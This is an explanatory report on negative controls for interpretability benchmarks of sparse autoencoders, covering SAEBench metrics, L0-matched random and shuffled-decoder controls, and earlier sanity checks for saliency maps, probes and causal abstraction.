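# Random-feature and permuted-decoder controls for interpretability benchmarks

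## What do interpretability benchmarks score, and what is a negative control?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. One of its core tools for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the language model's internal numbers as a short list of features, in the hope that each feature matches a concept a person could name. Researchers use benchmarks to rank the many kinds of SAE they have built. A negative control is a test of the benchmark itself, in which researchers run it on an SAE they have deliberately broken and check whether the score drops.

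### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, which is a long vector of numbers. Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google that SAE researchers often use, has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things.

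The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog" (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of 2,304 dimensions can have at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network has more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

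Overlap does little harm when few features are present at once. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with strength $t$, a reading along its own direction gives $t$, and a reading along either of the others gives $-t/2$. Discarding the negative readings then recovers all three features exactly from two dimensions. But if all three are present equally, their directions cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that state from one with no features present.

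Larger spaces can hold far more features than this example suggests. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an artificial test bed by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, includes an estimate that interference between feature directions grows only logarithmically with the number of features. A billion features in about 2,000 dimensions, roughly the width of Gemma-2-2b's activations, would interfere about as much as 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The dimension of the activation is therefore a poor guide to how many features there are to find.

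### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo the sum. It takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

The first line is the encoder, which produces a vector $z$ with many more entries than $x$ (often 16,384 or 65,536). Each entry is one latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. In the simplest SAEs, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps only the largest values across a batch of tokens. The second line is the decoder, in which each latent $j$ has a decoder vector $d_j$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus the sum of the active latents' decoder vectors, each multiplied by its latent's activation.

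A latent thus has two separate sets of weights. Its encoder weights determine on which tokens it is active, and its decoder vector determines what it adds when it is. Nothing in the equations forces the two to agree. They come to agree, if they do, because training pushes down a loss that depends on both:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations, which pushes them towards zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the activations sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. Some SAEs drop the penalty and instead fix the number of active latents.

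Two numbers summarise how well this has worked. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A commonly used SAE for Gemma-2-2b has 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 125, so fewer than one latent in a hundred is active at a time. Explained variance measures fidelity, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

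A perfect reconstruction scores 1. An SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't measure whether its latents are meaningful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *SAEBench*. An infinitely wide SAE could assign every activation its own latent, which would achieve perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing about the model.

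### Why the benchmarks use proxies

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers can't compare the decoder vectors with them directly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives this as the reason why benchmarking SAEs is harder than most evaluation in machine learning. Researchers can make the comparison on artificial activations, whose features they choose themselves, but the results apply to a real model only as far as the artificial activations resemble the real ones.

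For real models, researchers use proxies. They pick tasks that an SAE with meaningful latents should do well on, and treat a good score as a sign that the latents are meaningful. This inference holds only if an SAE without meaningful latents would do badly.

SAEBench collects such tasks into one suite. Karvonen and colleagues released it with eight metrics and more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, and it has since become the standard. In May 2026 Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of six of its evaluations, including one that the maintainers added after the original paper. He left out the unlearning metric, which needs a chat model, and two metrics that measure specific faults rather than overall quality.

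### The six evaluations

Three of the six read the latents without changing the language model. Most of them rely on a probe, a simple linear classifier trained to predict a label from a vector of numbers.

Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks that Karvonen and colleagues built from five labelled datasets: biographies with the person's profession, product reviews, news articles, source code, and parliamentary proceedings in several languages. For each task, they run the texts through the SAE, average each latent over the tokens of a text, and keep the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between the yes and no examples, with $k$ equal to 1, 2 or 5. They then train a probe on those latents, and the score is its accuracy on unseen texts. High accuracy from a single latent suggests that the SAE has a latent dedicated to the concept.

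Sae-probes is similar to sparse probing but larger. It comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets. Some are hard, and the questions include whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence logically entails another, and whether an athlete is a basketball player. Like sparse probing, the paper selects latents by the difference in average activation, but it reads the activation only at the last token. Its probe has an L1 penalty, with the strength chosen by cross-validation (trying several values on held-out portions of the training data). The paper scores probes by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random yes example above a random no example. The SAEBench version also reports accuracy.

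Automated interpretation, or autointerp, tests about 1,000 randomly chosen latents on a large sample of text. For each latent, a language model reads passages that strongly activate it and writes a short description of what the latent responds to. A language-model judge then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Ten of these passages are drawn at random, and the other four are ones that activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

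The other three evaluations intervene. They change some latents, use the decoder to turn the change into a new activation, and measure what follows. In two of them, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, the intervention is to set a chosen set $L$ of latents to zero. Karvonen and colleagues add the SAE's original reconstruction error back afterwards, so that the SAE's general inaccuracy does not disturb the result. The altered activation is then

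$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in L} z_j\, d_j$$

which is the original activation minus whatever the chosen latents had contributed.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses texts from several related classes, such as biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The experimenters train one probe per class on the model's own activations, find the $N$ latents that matter most to each probe, and set those latents to zero, one class at a time. The score is the drop in accuracy of the class's own probe minus the average drop of the other probes. If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by ten percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of two, that class contributes 0.08.

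Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from deliberately lopsided data, such as a set in which every professor is male and every nurse female. A probe that learns profession from this set will lean on gender as well. The experimenters zero the $N$ latents most associated with gender and test the probe on balanced data. They then compute

$$\frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

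where the three terms are the accuracies of the probe after the removal, of the same probe before it, and of a probe trained directly on the wanted concept. Suppose the biased probe gets 60% right, the oracle 90%, and the treated probe 75%: the score is 0.5. For both SCR and TPP the choice of $N$ matters. SAEBench covers values up to 500, and Chanin treats 10 as the canonical setting, though Karvonen and colleagues themselves present their main results at 20.

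RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues devised before SAEBench existed, uses prompts about cities and Nobel laureates to test whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. To make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, the experimenters learn which latents to copy from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", decode the result and put it back into the model. The cause score measures how often the model's answer about the country changes as intended. The isolation score measures how often its other answers stay the same, such as that Parisians speak French. The headline score, disentanglement, is the average of the two. (Chanin describes the three scores differently, but his figures for one SAE, 0.676 for cause, 0.736 for isolation and 0.706 for disentanglement, fit the average.) The experimenters don't add the reconstruction error back, so a poor reconstruction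 can itself lower the score.

### Controls, chance and floor

A chemist who measures lead in tap water also tests a blank, a sample of purified water with no lead in it. The blank is a negative control. If it gives the same reading as the tap water, that reading is not evidence of lead in the tap water. The chemist usually also tests a positive control, a sample with a known amount of lead added, to check that the instrument responds to lead.

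A negative control for an SAE benchmark is an SAE with its learned content destroyed, for instance by replacing all its weights with random numbers or by shuffling the decoder vectors among the latents. A valid benchmark should score it at the bottom. A positive control is an SAE known to be correct, and it should score at the top. Chanin built one for artificial activations, with true feature directions as its 4,096 decoder vectors and an encoder that returns their exact strengths. Nobody can build this kind of positive control for a real language model, because it would require a list of the model's true features, which nobody has. The closest substitute is a strong supervised method, such as the one Karvonen and colleagues ran on RAVEL as an upper reference point, which had a disentanglement score of 0.87.

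A test question can also serve as a negative control. Chanin trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial data containing 16,384 features, then tested them on rare features that they presumably had no room to learn. If an SAE scores well on those features, the benchmark is measuring something other than what the SAE has learned.

Some SAEs with random parts are only partial negative controls. Korznikov and colleagues hold either the encoder or the decoder at or near its random starting values and train everything else. Shi and colleagues point out that such a frozen baseline keeps some learned content. We therefore shouldn't expect it to score at the very bottom.

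The chance level is the score of blind guessing, and it depends on the task format. It is 0.5 on a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer, and a probe that ranks at random also has an AUC of 0.5. In autointerp, only four of the 14 passages are chosen because they activate the latent, so a judge who ignored the description and always answered "none of them" would be right on about ten of the 14, a score of roughly 0.71.

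The floor is the score that a control without learned content gets, and finding it takes an experiment. It can be well above chance. In Chanin's audit, an SAE with random weights reached an accuracy of 0.744 on sparse probing, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE. Chanin warns that someone who saw only the 0.744 might mistake it for a weak but real success.

A benchmark separates a trained SAE from a control when it scores the trained SAE higher by more than noise. This is mainly reseed noise, the spread of scores from evaluating the same SAE with different random seeds. If the benchmark does not separate them, the control has passed. A pass counts against the benchmark, because it gave about the same score to an SAE with learned content and one without it.

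Chanin's audit uses "pass" and "fail" the other way round. In the audit, a control "fails" a benchmark when its score stays within noise of the trained SAE's, and "passes" when its score collapses. The audit therefore lists the shuffled decoder as failing sparse probing because it scored within noise of the trained SAE, which counts as a pass under the definition used here.

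## Why does an interpretability score need a control that should fail?

An interpretability tool usually produces something that looks like an explanation, whatever the network, so a good score or a convincing picture doesn't establish that the tool has found anything the network learned. Researchers discovered this with tools other than SAEs, by running them on networks with random weights or training them to predict meaningless labels. Several tools did almost as well as they had with trained networks or meaningful labels. Some of these controls had faults that anyone designing a control for SAEs could repeat.

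### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to an image classifier. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the score that a network gives to a class such as "bird" for the image $x$, the map is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

A gradient map has one entry per pixel, which measures how much the network's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. These maps look noisy, so researchers have proposed many alternatives. Guided backpropagation, for instance, computes the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Its maps have clear outlines and look much more like explanations.

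Clear outlines are weak evidence, however. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an edge detector also produces them, though it only marks abrupt changes in brightness and uses neither the network nor its training data. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues therefore devised two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

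The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the top layer (the one nearest the output) down to the bottom. After randomising each layer, the experimenters compute the map again and compare it with the original. They ran this test on Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the network recognises birds ought to change.

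The gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of the network the experimenters randomised. Adebayo and colleagues say that guided backpropagation "fails" the test; in this report's benchmark terms, the random network is a negative control that passed.

In the second test, the experimenters shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right, which it can do only by memorising them. On new images it does no better than guessing. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of a digit as evidence for its class, and someone who saw only the map could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

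For some methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. One such method multiplies each gradient entry by the value of its pixel. When they compared only the sizes of the entries, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. When they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Images of digits on a black background show why. A black pixel has the value zero, so its product is zero whatever the gradient is. Even a random gradient therefore gives a map in the shape of the digit, with scrambled signs.

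### When the control is at fault

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the maps of a trained network and a random one can agree for reasons unrelated to the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit on an empty background. A random network may well respond more to the digit than to the background, in which case an accurate map of that network highlights the digit, as does an accurate map of the trained network. Many ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the same problem because they show a single object in the centre.

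Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network and a random one ought to rely on different parts of the image. In one, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from the espresso's group. The trained network got about 77% of the pairs right. Its guided backpropagation maps marked only the espresso, whereas the maps for a random network marked both photographs. Plain gradient maps showed the same difference. The evidence consists of example maps, with no similarity score over a whole test set, but a few clear changes are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights. The result also makes the check less useful, because if both methods respond to the weights on a suitable task, the check gives no reason to prefer either.

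In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined why guided backpropagation did badly under randomisation but well on another kind of test. It clearly beat the gradient methods when they blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured how far the network's score for the class fell. They traced the conflict to two faults in the randomisation test.

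One fault is that the comparison rewards noise. A common measure of similarity between two images, SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between a patch of map $A$ and the same patch of map $B$, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, and $C_2$ is a constant. Suppose a method ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time. The covariance would be zero and the factor would be close to zero, provided $C_2$ is small next to the variances. Low similarity counts as sensitivity to the network, so this useless method would get nearly the best possible result. Gradients in ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues argue that gradient maps do well partly for this reason.

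The other fault is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, whether their weights are learned or random. An accurate map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a result for a single neuron with random weights. It implies that if the neuron has two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When the experimenters randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely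 would have been wrong.

Both critiques accept that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation changes a method's maps at all, but can't rank the methods whose maps do change. Researchers still use the test. For a new image classifier, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps made before and after randomisation, though the similarity was higher under one correlation measure than under another.

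If a control leaves an SAE benchmark score unchanged, the benchmark may be insensitive to learned content, or the control may have preserved the content that the benchmark measures.

### Probes and random labels

Probes raise a different worry because they are trained. A powerful enough probe might learn the task on its own from whatever the activations contain, so high accuracy might not show that the activations encode the property being probed for.

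In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can do by itself. They used ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word based on its context. The task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or adjective.

For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Cat" might be an adverb throughout. The random tags have roughly the same frequencies as the real ones, but they reflect nothing about English, so ELMo can't have learned them. To predict them, a probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. For words that don't occur in the training data, it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang then define

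$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated rules. The table gives accuracies in per cent and selectivity in percentage points for part-of-speech tagging.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
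| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units has the highest accuracy of the three on the real tags, at 97.3%. But it also learned 92.8% of the meaningless tags, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. The linear probe is almost as accurate on the real tags and much worse at memorising the meaningless ones. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point and raised selectivity by about 12 points. On a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically, a probe with 1,000 hidden units was slightly more accurate on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

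Hewitt and Liang also tried the more familiar control, a network with random weights. It took the same word vectors as ELMo but had learned nothing about how words combine. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this network, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. By itself, this comparison might suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

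The two networks differed more on the control task. The probe's accuracy on random tags was 75.7% on the random network and 65.2% on ELMo's second layer, so selectivity was 20.6 and 31.4 points respectively. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and the random network keeps that identity easy to read. ELMo's second layer makes it harder to read, so a probe there must get more of its accuracy from something ELMo learned. Two systems can thus get nearly the same score for different reasons. When a control matches the trained model, the score doesn't distinguish them, but the trained model may still have learned something.

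*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks after testing a method that obtains the tags by prompting the language model. The method got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. That small gap would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't carry information about random labels, which would mean that accuracy on those labels comes only from the probe. The objection is reasonable because the random tags depend on the word, and activations do carry information about the word. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support it, since the accuracy of the same kind of linear probe on random tags varied by more than ten points depending on the underlying network.

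*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring description length instead of choosing probes by their selectivity. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that reaches high accuracy by memorising needs more bits, so the measure reflects the effort needed to reach that accuracy as well as the accuracy itself.

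Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probes. In newer versions, experimenters design the meaningless labels around the specific shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The experimenters therefore shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between success and position but breaks every other link. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and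 0.263 for another. This is much better evidence than a high AUC alone, because position can't account for the difference.

### Matching algorithms to random networks

Probes only read activations, so they may detect a property that the network encodes but doesn't use. Causal abstraction is meant to avoid this problem by intervening on the network. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be running, changes one of the algorithm's internal variables, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still produce the same output.

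*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how much such agreement proves. In one task, the model must complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone. The correct completion is "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks the name using a single internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

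To test the algorithm, the experimenters take two prompts with different name orders. They run the algorithm on the first prompt but set its variable to the value from the second, which switches the name it outputs. They then make the same swap in the network, replacing the part of the activation that is supposed to hold the variable with the same part from the second prompt. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

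The experimenters don't know in advance which part of the activation holds the variable, so they train an alignment map to find it. The map $\phi$ is a reversible function that re-expresses an activation $h$ in new coordinates, with some of the coordinates reserved for the variable. The intervention replaces those coordinates and converts the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h),\, \phi(h_{\text{other}}))\big)$$

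Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the outputs agree as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers usually restrict $\phi$ to linear maps, in effect rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, so Sutter and colleagues also tried reversible neural networks for $\phi$.

They applied the method to Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models learned the task, but with the flexible maps the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size perfectly or almost perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map gave near-perfect agreement at every checkpoint, including those before the model could do the task. With linear maps, agreement tracked the model's ability much more closely and became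 near perfect only once training was complete.

A random network can get such a result because it loses little information about its input. Different prompts lead to different activations, so a flexible enough map can compute the right answer from the activation and then output a new activation that the remaining layers happen to turn into that answer. The map then does the computation that the experimenters credit to the network. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, including that the network gives every input a different activation and that it solves the task. The experiments go further than the theorem in one respect, since the random models don't solve the task.

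The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and training may not find it. On a smaller task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, even the flexible maps stayed at about 50% agreement with an algorithm that copies the first of four inputs. The authors think those maps were too small. In another experiment, they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, and agreement was low. A test on new names would therefore have exposed the false match without any random network.

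These results count against unrestricted alignment maps much more than against the linear maps that most researchers use. But Sutter and colleagues found that agreement under a linear map sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that a linear map can also supply part of the answer. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant information linearly, and admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that it does so here.

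### Describing activations in words

Some newer tools use a second language model, called a verbaliser, to put a target model's activations into words. The verbaliser receives the activations and answers questions about them. Benchmarks score whether its answers are correct.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests these benchmarks with a control language model that receives the same question and the text the target model read, but not the target's activations. For some tasks, descriptions of the activations seemed to add nothing to what the verbaliser could get from the text.

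Suppose the target model reads a passage about Berlin and the question is which country the city is in. Any competent language model can answer "Germany" from the passage. A verbaliser that answers "Germany" may have read this from the target's activations, or it may have picked out only the word "Berlin" and supplied the country from its own knowledge. The second possibility is especially hard to rule out when the verbaliser and the target are copies of the same model, as in some of the paper's experiments, because both know the same facts.

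A better benchmark would ask for privileged information, meaning something about the target model that can't be found in its input. A model given only that input text should then do badly. The result applies to particular tasks and doesn't show whether verbalisers can report privileged information when a question requires it.

This control removes the source of information that the tool is supposed to use and leaves everything else available. The result is easy to interpret because the control involves no randomness, so there is no dispute about how much learned structure survives in a partly randomised network.

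### The dead salmon

In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis showed apparent activity in its brain. This kind of analysis divides the scan into thousands of small volumes and tests each one separately. If there were 10,000 volumes and each test had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about ten volumes would seem active even if the brain were inactive. The study recommended using standard statistical corrections for the number of tests.

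The salmon is a negative control for the whole analysis, and it discredits only the uncorrected version. *Go Figure* (2025) points out that many readers misunderstood the message because the study's famous picture shows the results before correction, and there is no matching picture of the results afterwards. It prints the two side by side and repeats the demonstration with a new salmon.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the comparison to neural networks. It cites work in which saliency methods, probes, SAEs, causal abstraction and searches for circuits (small parts of a network that carry out a task) gave plausible explanations of random networks. The paper argues that researchers should treat interpretability findings as statistical claims about causes and apply the safeguards such claims need. It also predicts that the problem will be harder to fix than it was in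 neuroscience. Correcting for the number of tests addresses false alarms, but many different explanations can fit the same behaviour in a neural network, even if a researcher tests only one of them.

The underlying argument is a matter of probability. Let $H$ be the claim that a tool has found something the network learned, and let $s$ be a high score. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid s)}{P(\text{not } H \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid H)}{P(s \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

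The first fraction on the right determines how much the score should change anyone's mind, so a high score is strong evidence only if a tool that has found nothing would rarely get one. Suppose the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and a tool that has found something real would get a high score 90% of the time. If a tool that has found nothing would get a high score 80% of the time, a high score raises the probability of the claim to only 53%. If a tool that has found nothing would get one 5% of the time, the same score raises the probability to about 95%.

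Researchers can't estimate $P(s \mid \text{not } H)$ from the real tool's score, however high it is. They need a negative control, and the estimate is only as good as the match between the control and "not $H$". The right control for an SAE depends on the claim being tested. A control that shuffles the decoder vectors while leaving the encoder unchanged can test whether those vectors point in meaningful directions, but not whether the latents are active on the right tokens.

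## How are random-projection and shuffled-decoder controls built?

Both controls start from a trained SAE and need no further training. An L0-matched random projection replaces every learned weight with a random number. A permuted decoder keeps all the learned weights but assigns the decoder vectors to the wrong latents. Both can be run on the same benchmarks as a real SAE because, according to SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the software accepts any object with an encode method and a decode method.

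Chanin built both controls from one SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 124.7. It uses JumpReLU, so a latent is active only if its pre-activation, the number it computes from the model's activation, exceeds the latent's threshold.

### Random weights with matched sparsity

The random projection takes four steps:

1. Measure the trained SAE's L0.
2. Replace the encoder and decoder weights with random numbers, keeping the same number of latents.
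3. Run the language model on a calibration set of text and compute every latent's pre-activation on every token.
4. Choose a single threshold for all the latents, at the value that gives the control the trained SAE's L0.

Chanin used 20,000 calibration tokens and got an L0 of 124.5. He calls the control random_l0_matched, where "l0" means L0, though some text copies of the paper print it as random_10_matched.

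To reach the target, the average latent must be active on this share of tokens:

$$\frac{124.7}{16{,}384} \approx 0.0076$$

The calibration set yields about 328 million pre-activations, and the threshold is the value that about 2.5 million of them (0.76%) exceed. If the pre-activations of every latent followed a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same variance, the threshold would be near 2.43 standard deviations, but the construction doesn't depend on this assumption.

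L0 changes quickly with the threshold. Under the Gaussian assumption, L0 would be about 373 at a threshold of 2 standard deviations and about 22 at 3. At zero, half the latents would be active on every token, for an L0 of 8,192.

A control with the wrong L0 could score differently from the trained SAE for reasons unrelated to learning. In autointerp, a latent active on half of all tokens would activate on nearly every random passage, so a judge who always answered "none of them" would almost always be wrong. An intervention on ten latents can affect 8% of those active on a token when L0 is 125, but only about 0.1% when L0 is 8,192. If the threshold is too high, a latent may never activate, which gives a probe no information.

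In his tests on artificial activations, Chanin used both the matched control and a random SAE without a tuned threshold. The matched control in these tests had 4,096 latents and a target L0 of about 25, so each latent had to be active on about 0.61% of inputs. On Gemma-2-2b, he used only the matched control.

Korznikov and colleagues handled sparsity differently in a small comparison on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They took pretrained SAEs, made copies with the same design but random weights, and examined only latents that were active less than 0.1% of the time. The compared latents are therefore all rare, but the SAEs as a whole can still differ in L0, so this method is better suited to inspecting individual latents than to benchmarks that score a whole SAE.

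### What L0 matching leaves open

L0 is an average over tokens and latents, so two SAEs with the same L0 can behave differently. If the encoder has no bias and its weights are independent Gaussian draws, the pre-activations on any one token are Gaussian across latents, with a standard deviation proportional to the length of the activation vector. Tokens with longer activation vectors therefore have more active latents. If 125 latents are active on one token, about 350 would be active on a token whose activation vector is 20% longer, and about 20 on one whose vector is 20% shorter.

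Latents can also differ in how often they are active, because real activations don't average to zero. Suppose pre-activations have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of +1 for half the latents and −1 for the other half. A threshold of about 3.17 gives the right L0, but the latents with the higher mean are active on about 1.5% of tokens and the others on roughly one token in 60,000.

The trained SAE can correct for such differences because it learns a separate threshold for each latent. These thresholds range from 2.59 to 16.76, with a mean of 3.13. Chanin gave the control a single threshold, reasoning that a random encoder has no learned structure that would make separate thresholds useful. Copying the learned thresholds would make little sense because each one fits the scale of its own latent's learned weights.

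An experimenter could instead tune each random latent's threshold separately, so that it is active as often as the trained latent it is paired with. This control would be stricter, because if the trained SAE still scored higher, the gap couldn't be due to how often individual latents are active. The control would also contain slightly more learned content, because those frequencies come from training.

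Korznikov and colleagues draw the random vectors for their frozen baselines in two ways. They either sample all directions with equal probability, or use 100,000 tokens to estimate how the model's activations vary and sample more often from the directions in which they vary most. The second method builds information about the model into the vectors before any SAE training, so uniform directions are a cleaner negative control.

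The decoder vectors also need a random draw of their own. Many SAEs begin training with each decoder vector pointing the same way as its latent's encoder weights, and a random control built like that can reconstruct a surprising amount. Its active latents are the ones whose encoder weights happen to point somewhat towards the activation, so their decoder vectors do as well, and the sum of many such vectors points towards it more strongly. For Gaussian weights, the cosine similarity between the activation and the reconstruction (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) is roughly

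$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{1+S}}, \qquad S = \frac{125 \times 7.7}{2{,}304} \approx 0.42$$

where 125 is the number of active latents, 2,304 is the dimension of the activation, and 7.7 is the mean square of the active latents' pre-activations, measured in standard deviations. The result is about 0.54. If the experimenters draw the decoder vectors separately, the similarity is close to zero.

### Shuffled decoder vectors

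The permuted decoder is simpler to build:

1. Draw a random permutation $\pi$ of the latents.
2. Give each latent $j$ the decoder vector that used to belong to latent $\pi(j)$.
3. Leave the encoder, the thresholds and the decoder's constant term unchanged.

The reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x}' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_{\pi(j)}$$

Consider an SAE with three latents, no constant term, and the decoder vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Suppose the latent activations on some token are $(2, 0, 1)$. The intact SAE reconstructs

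$$2\,(1,0,0) + 0\,(0,1,0) + 1\,(0,0,1) = (2,0,1)$$

Now shift the decoder vectors round by one place, so that latent 1 gets $(0,1,0)$, latent 2 gets $(0,0,1)$ and latent 3 gets $(1,0,0)$. The latent activations are still $(2, 0, 1)$, because the encoder hasn't changed, but the reconstruction is

$$2\,(0,1,0) + 0\,(0,0,1) + 1\,(1,0,0) = (1,2,0)$$

If the original activation was $(2,0,1)$, the squared error has gone from 0 to 6. An SAE that always returned zero would have an error of only 5.

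A random permutation gives nearly every latent in a large SAE another latent's decoder vector. On average, one latent keeps its own, however many latents there are. If 125 of 16,384 latents are active on a token, about one of the 125 vectors in the shuffled sum also appears in the original sum.

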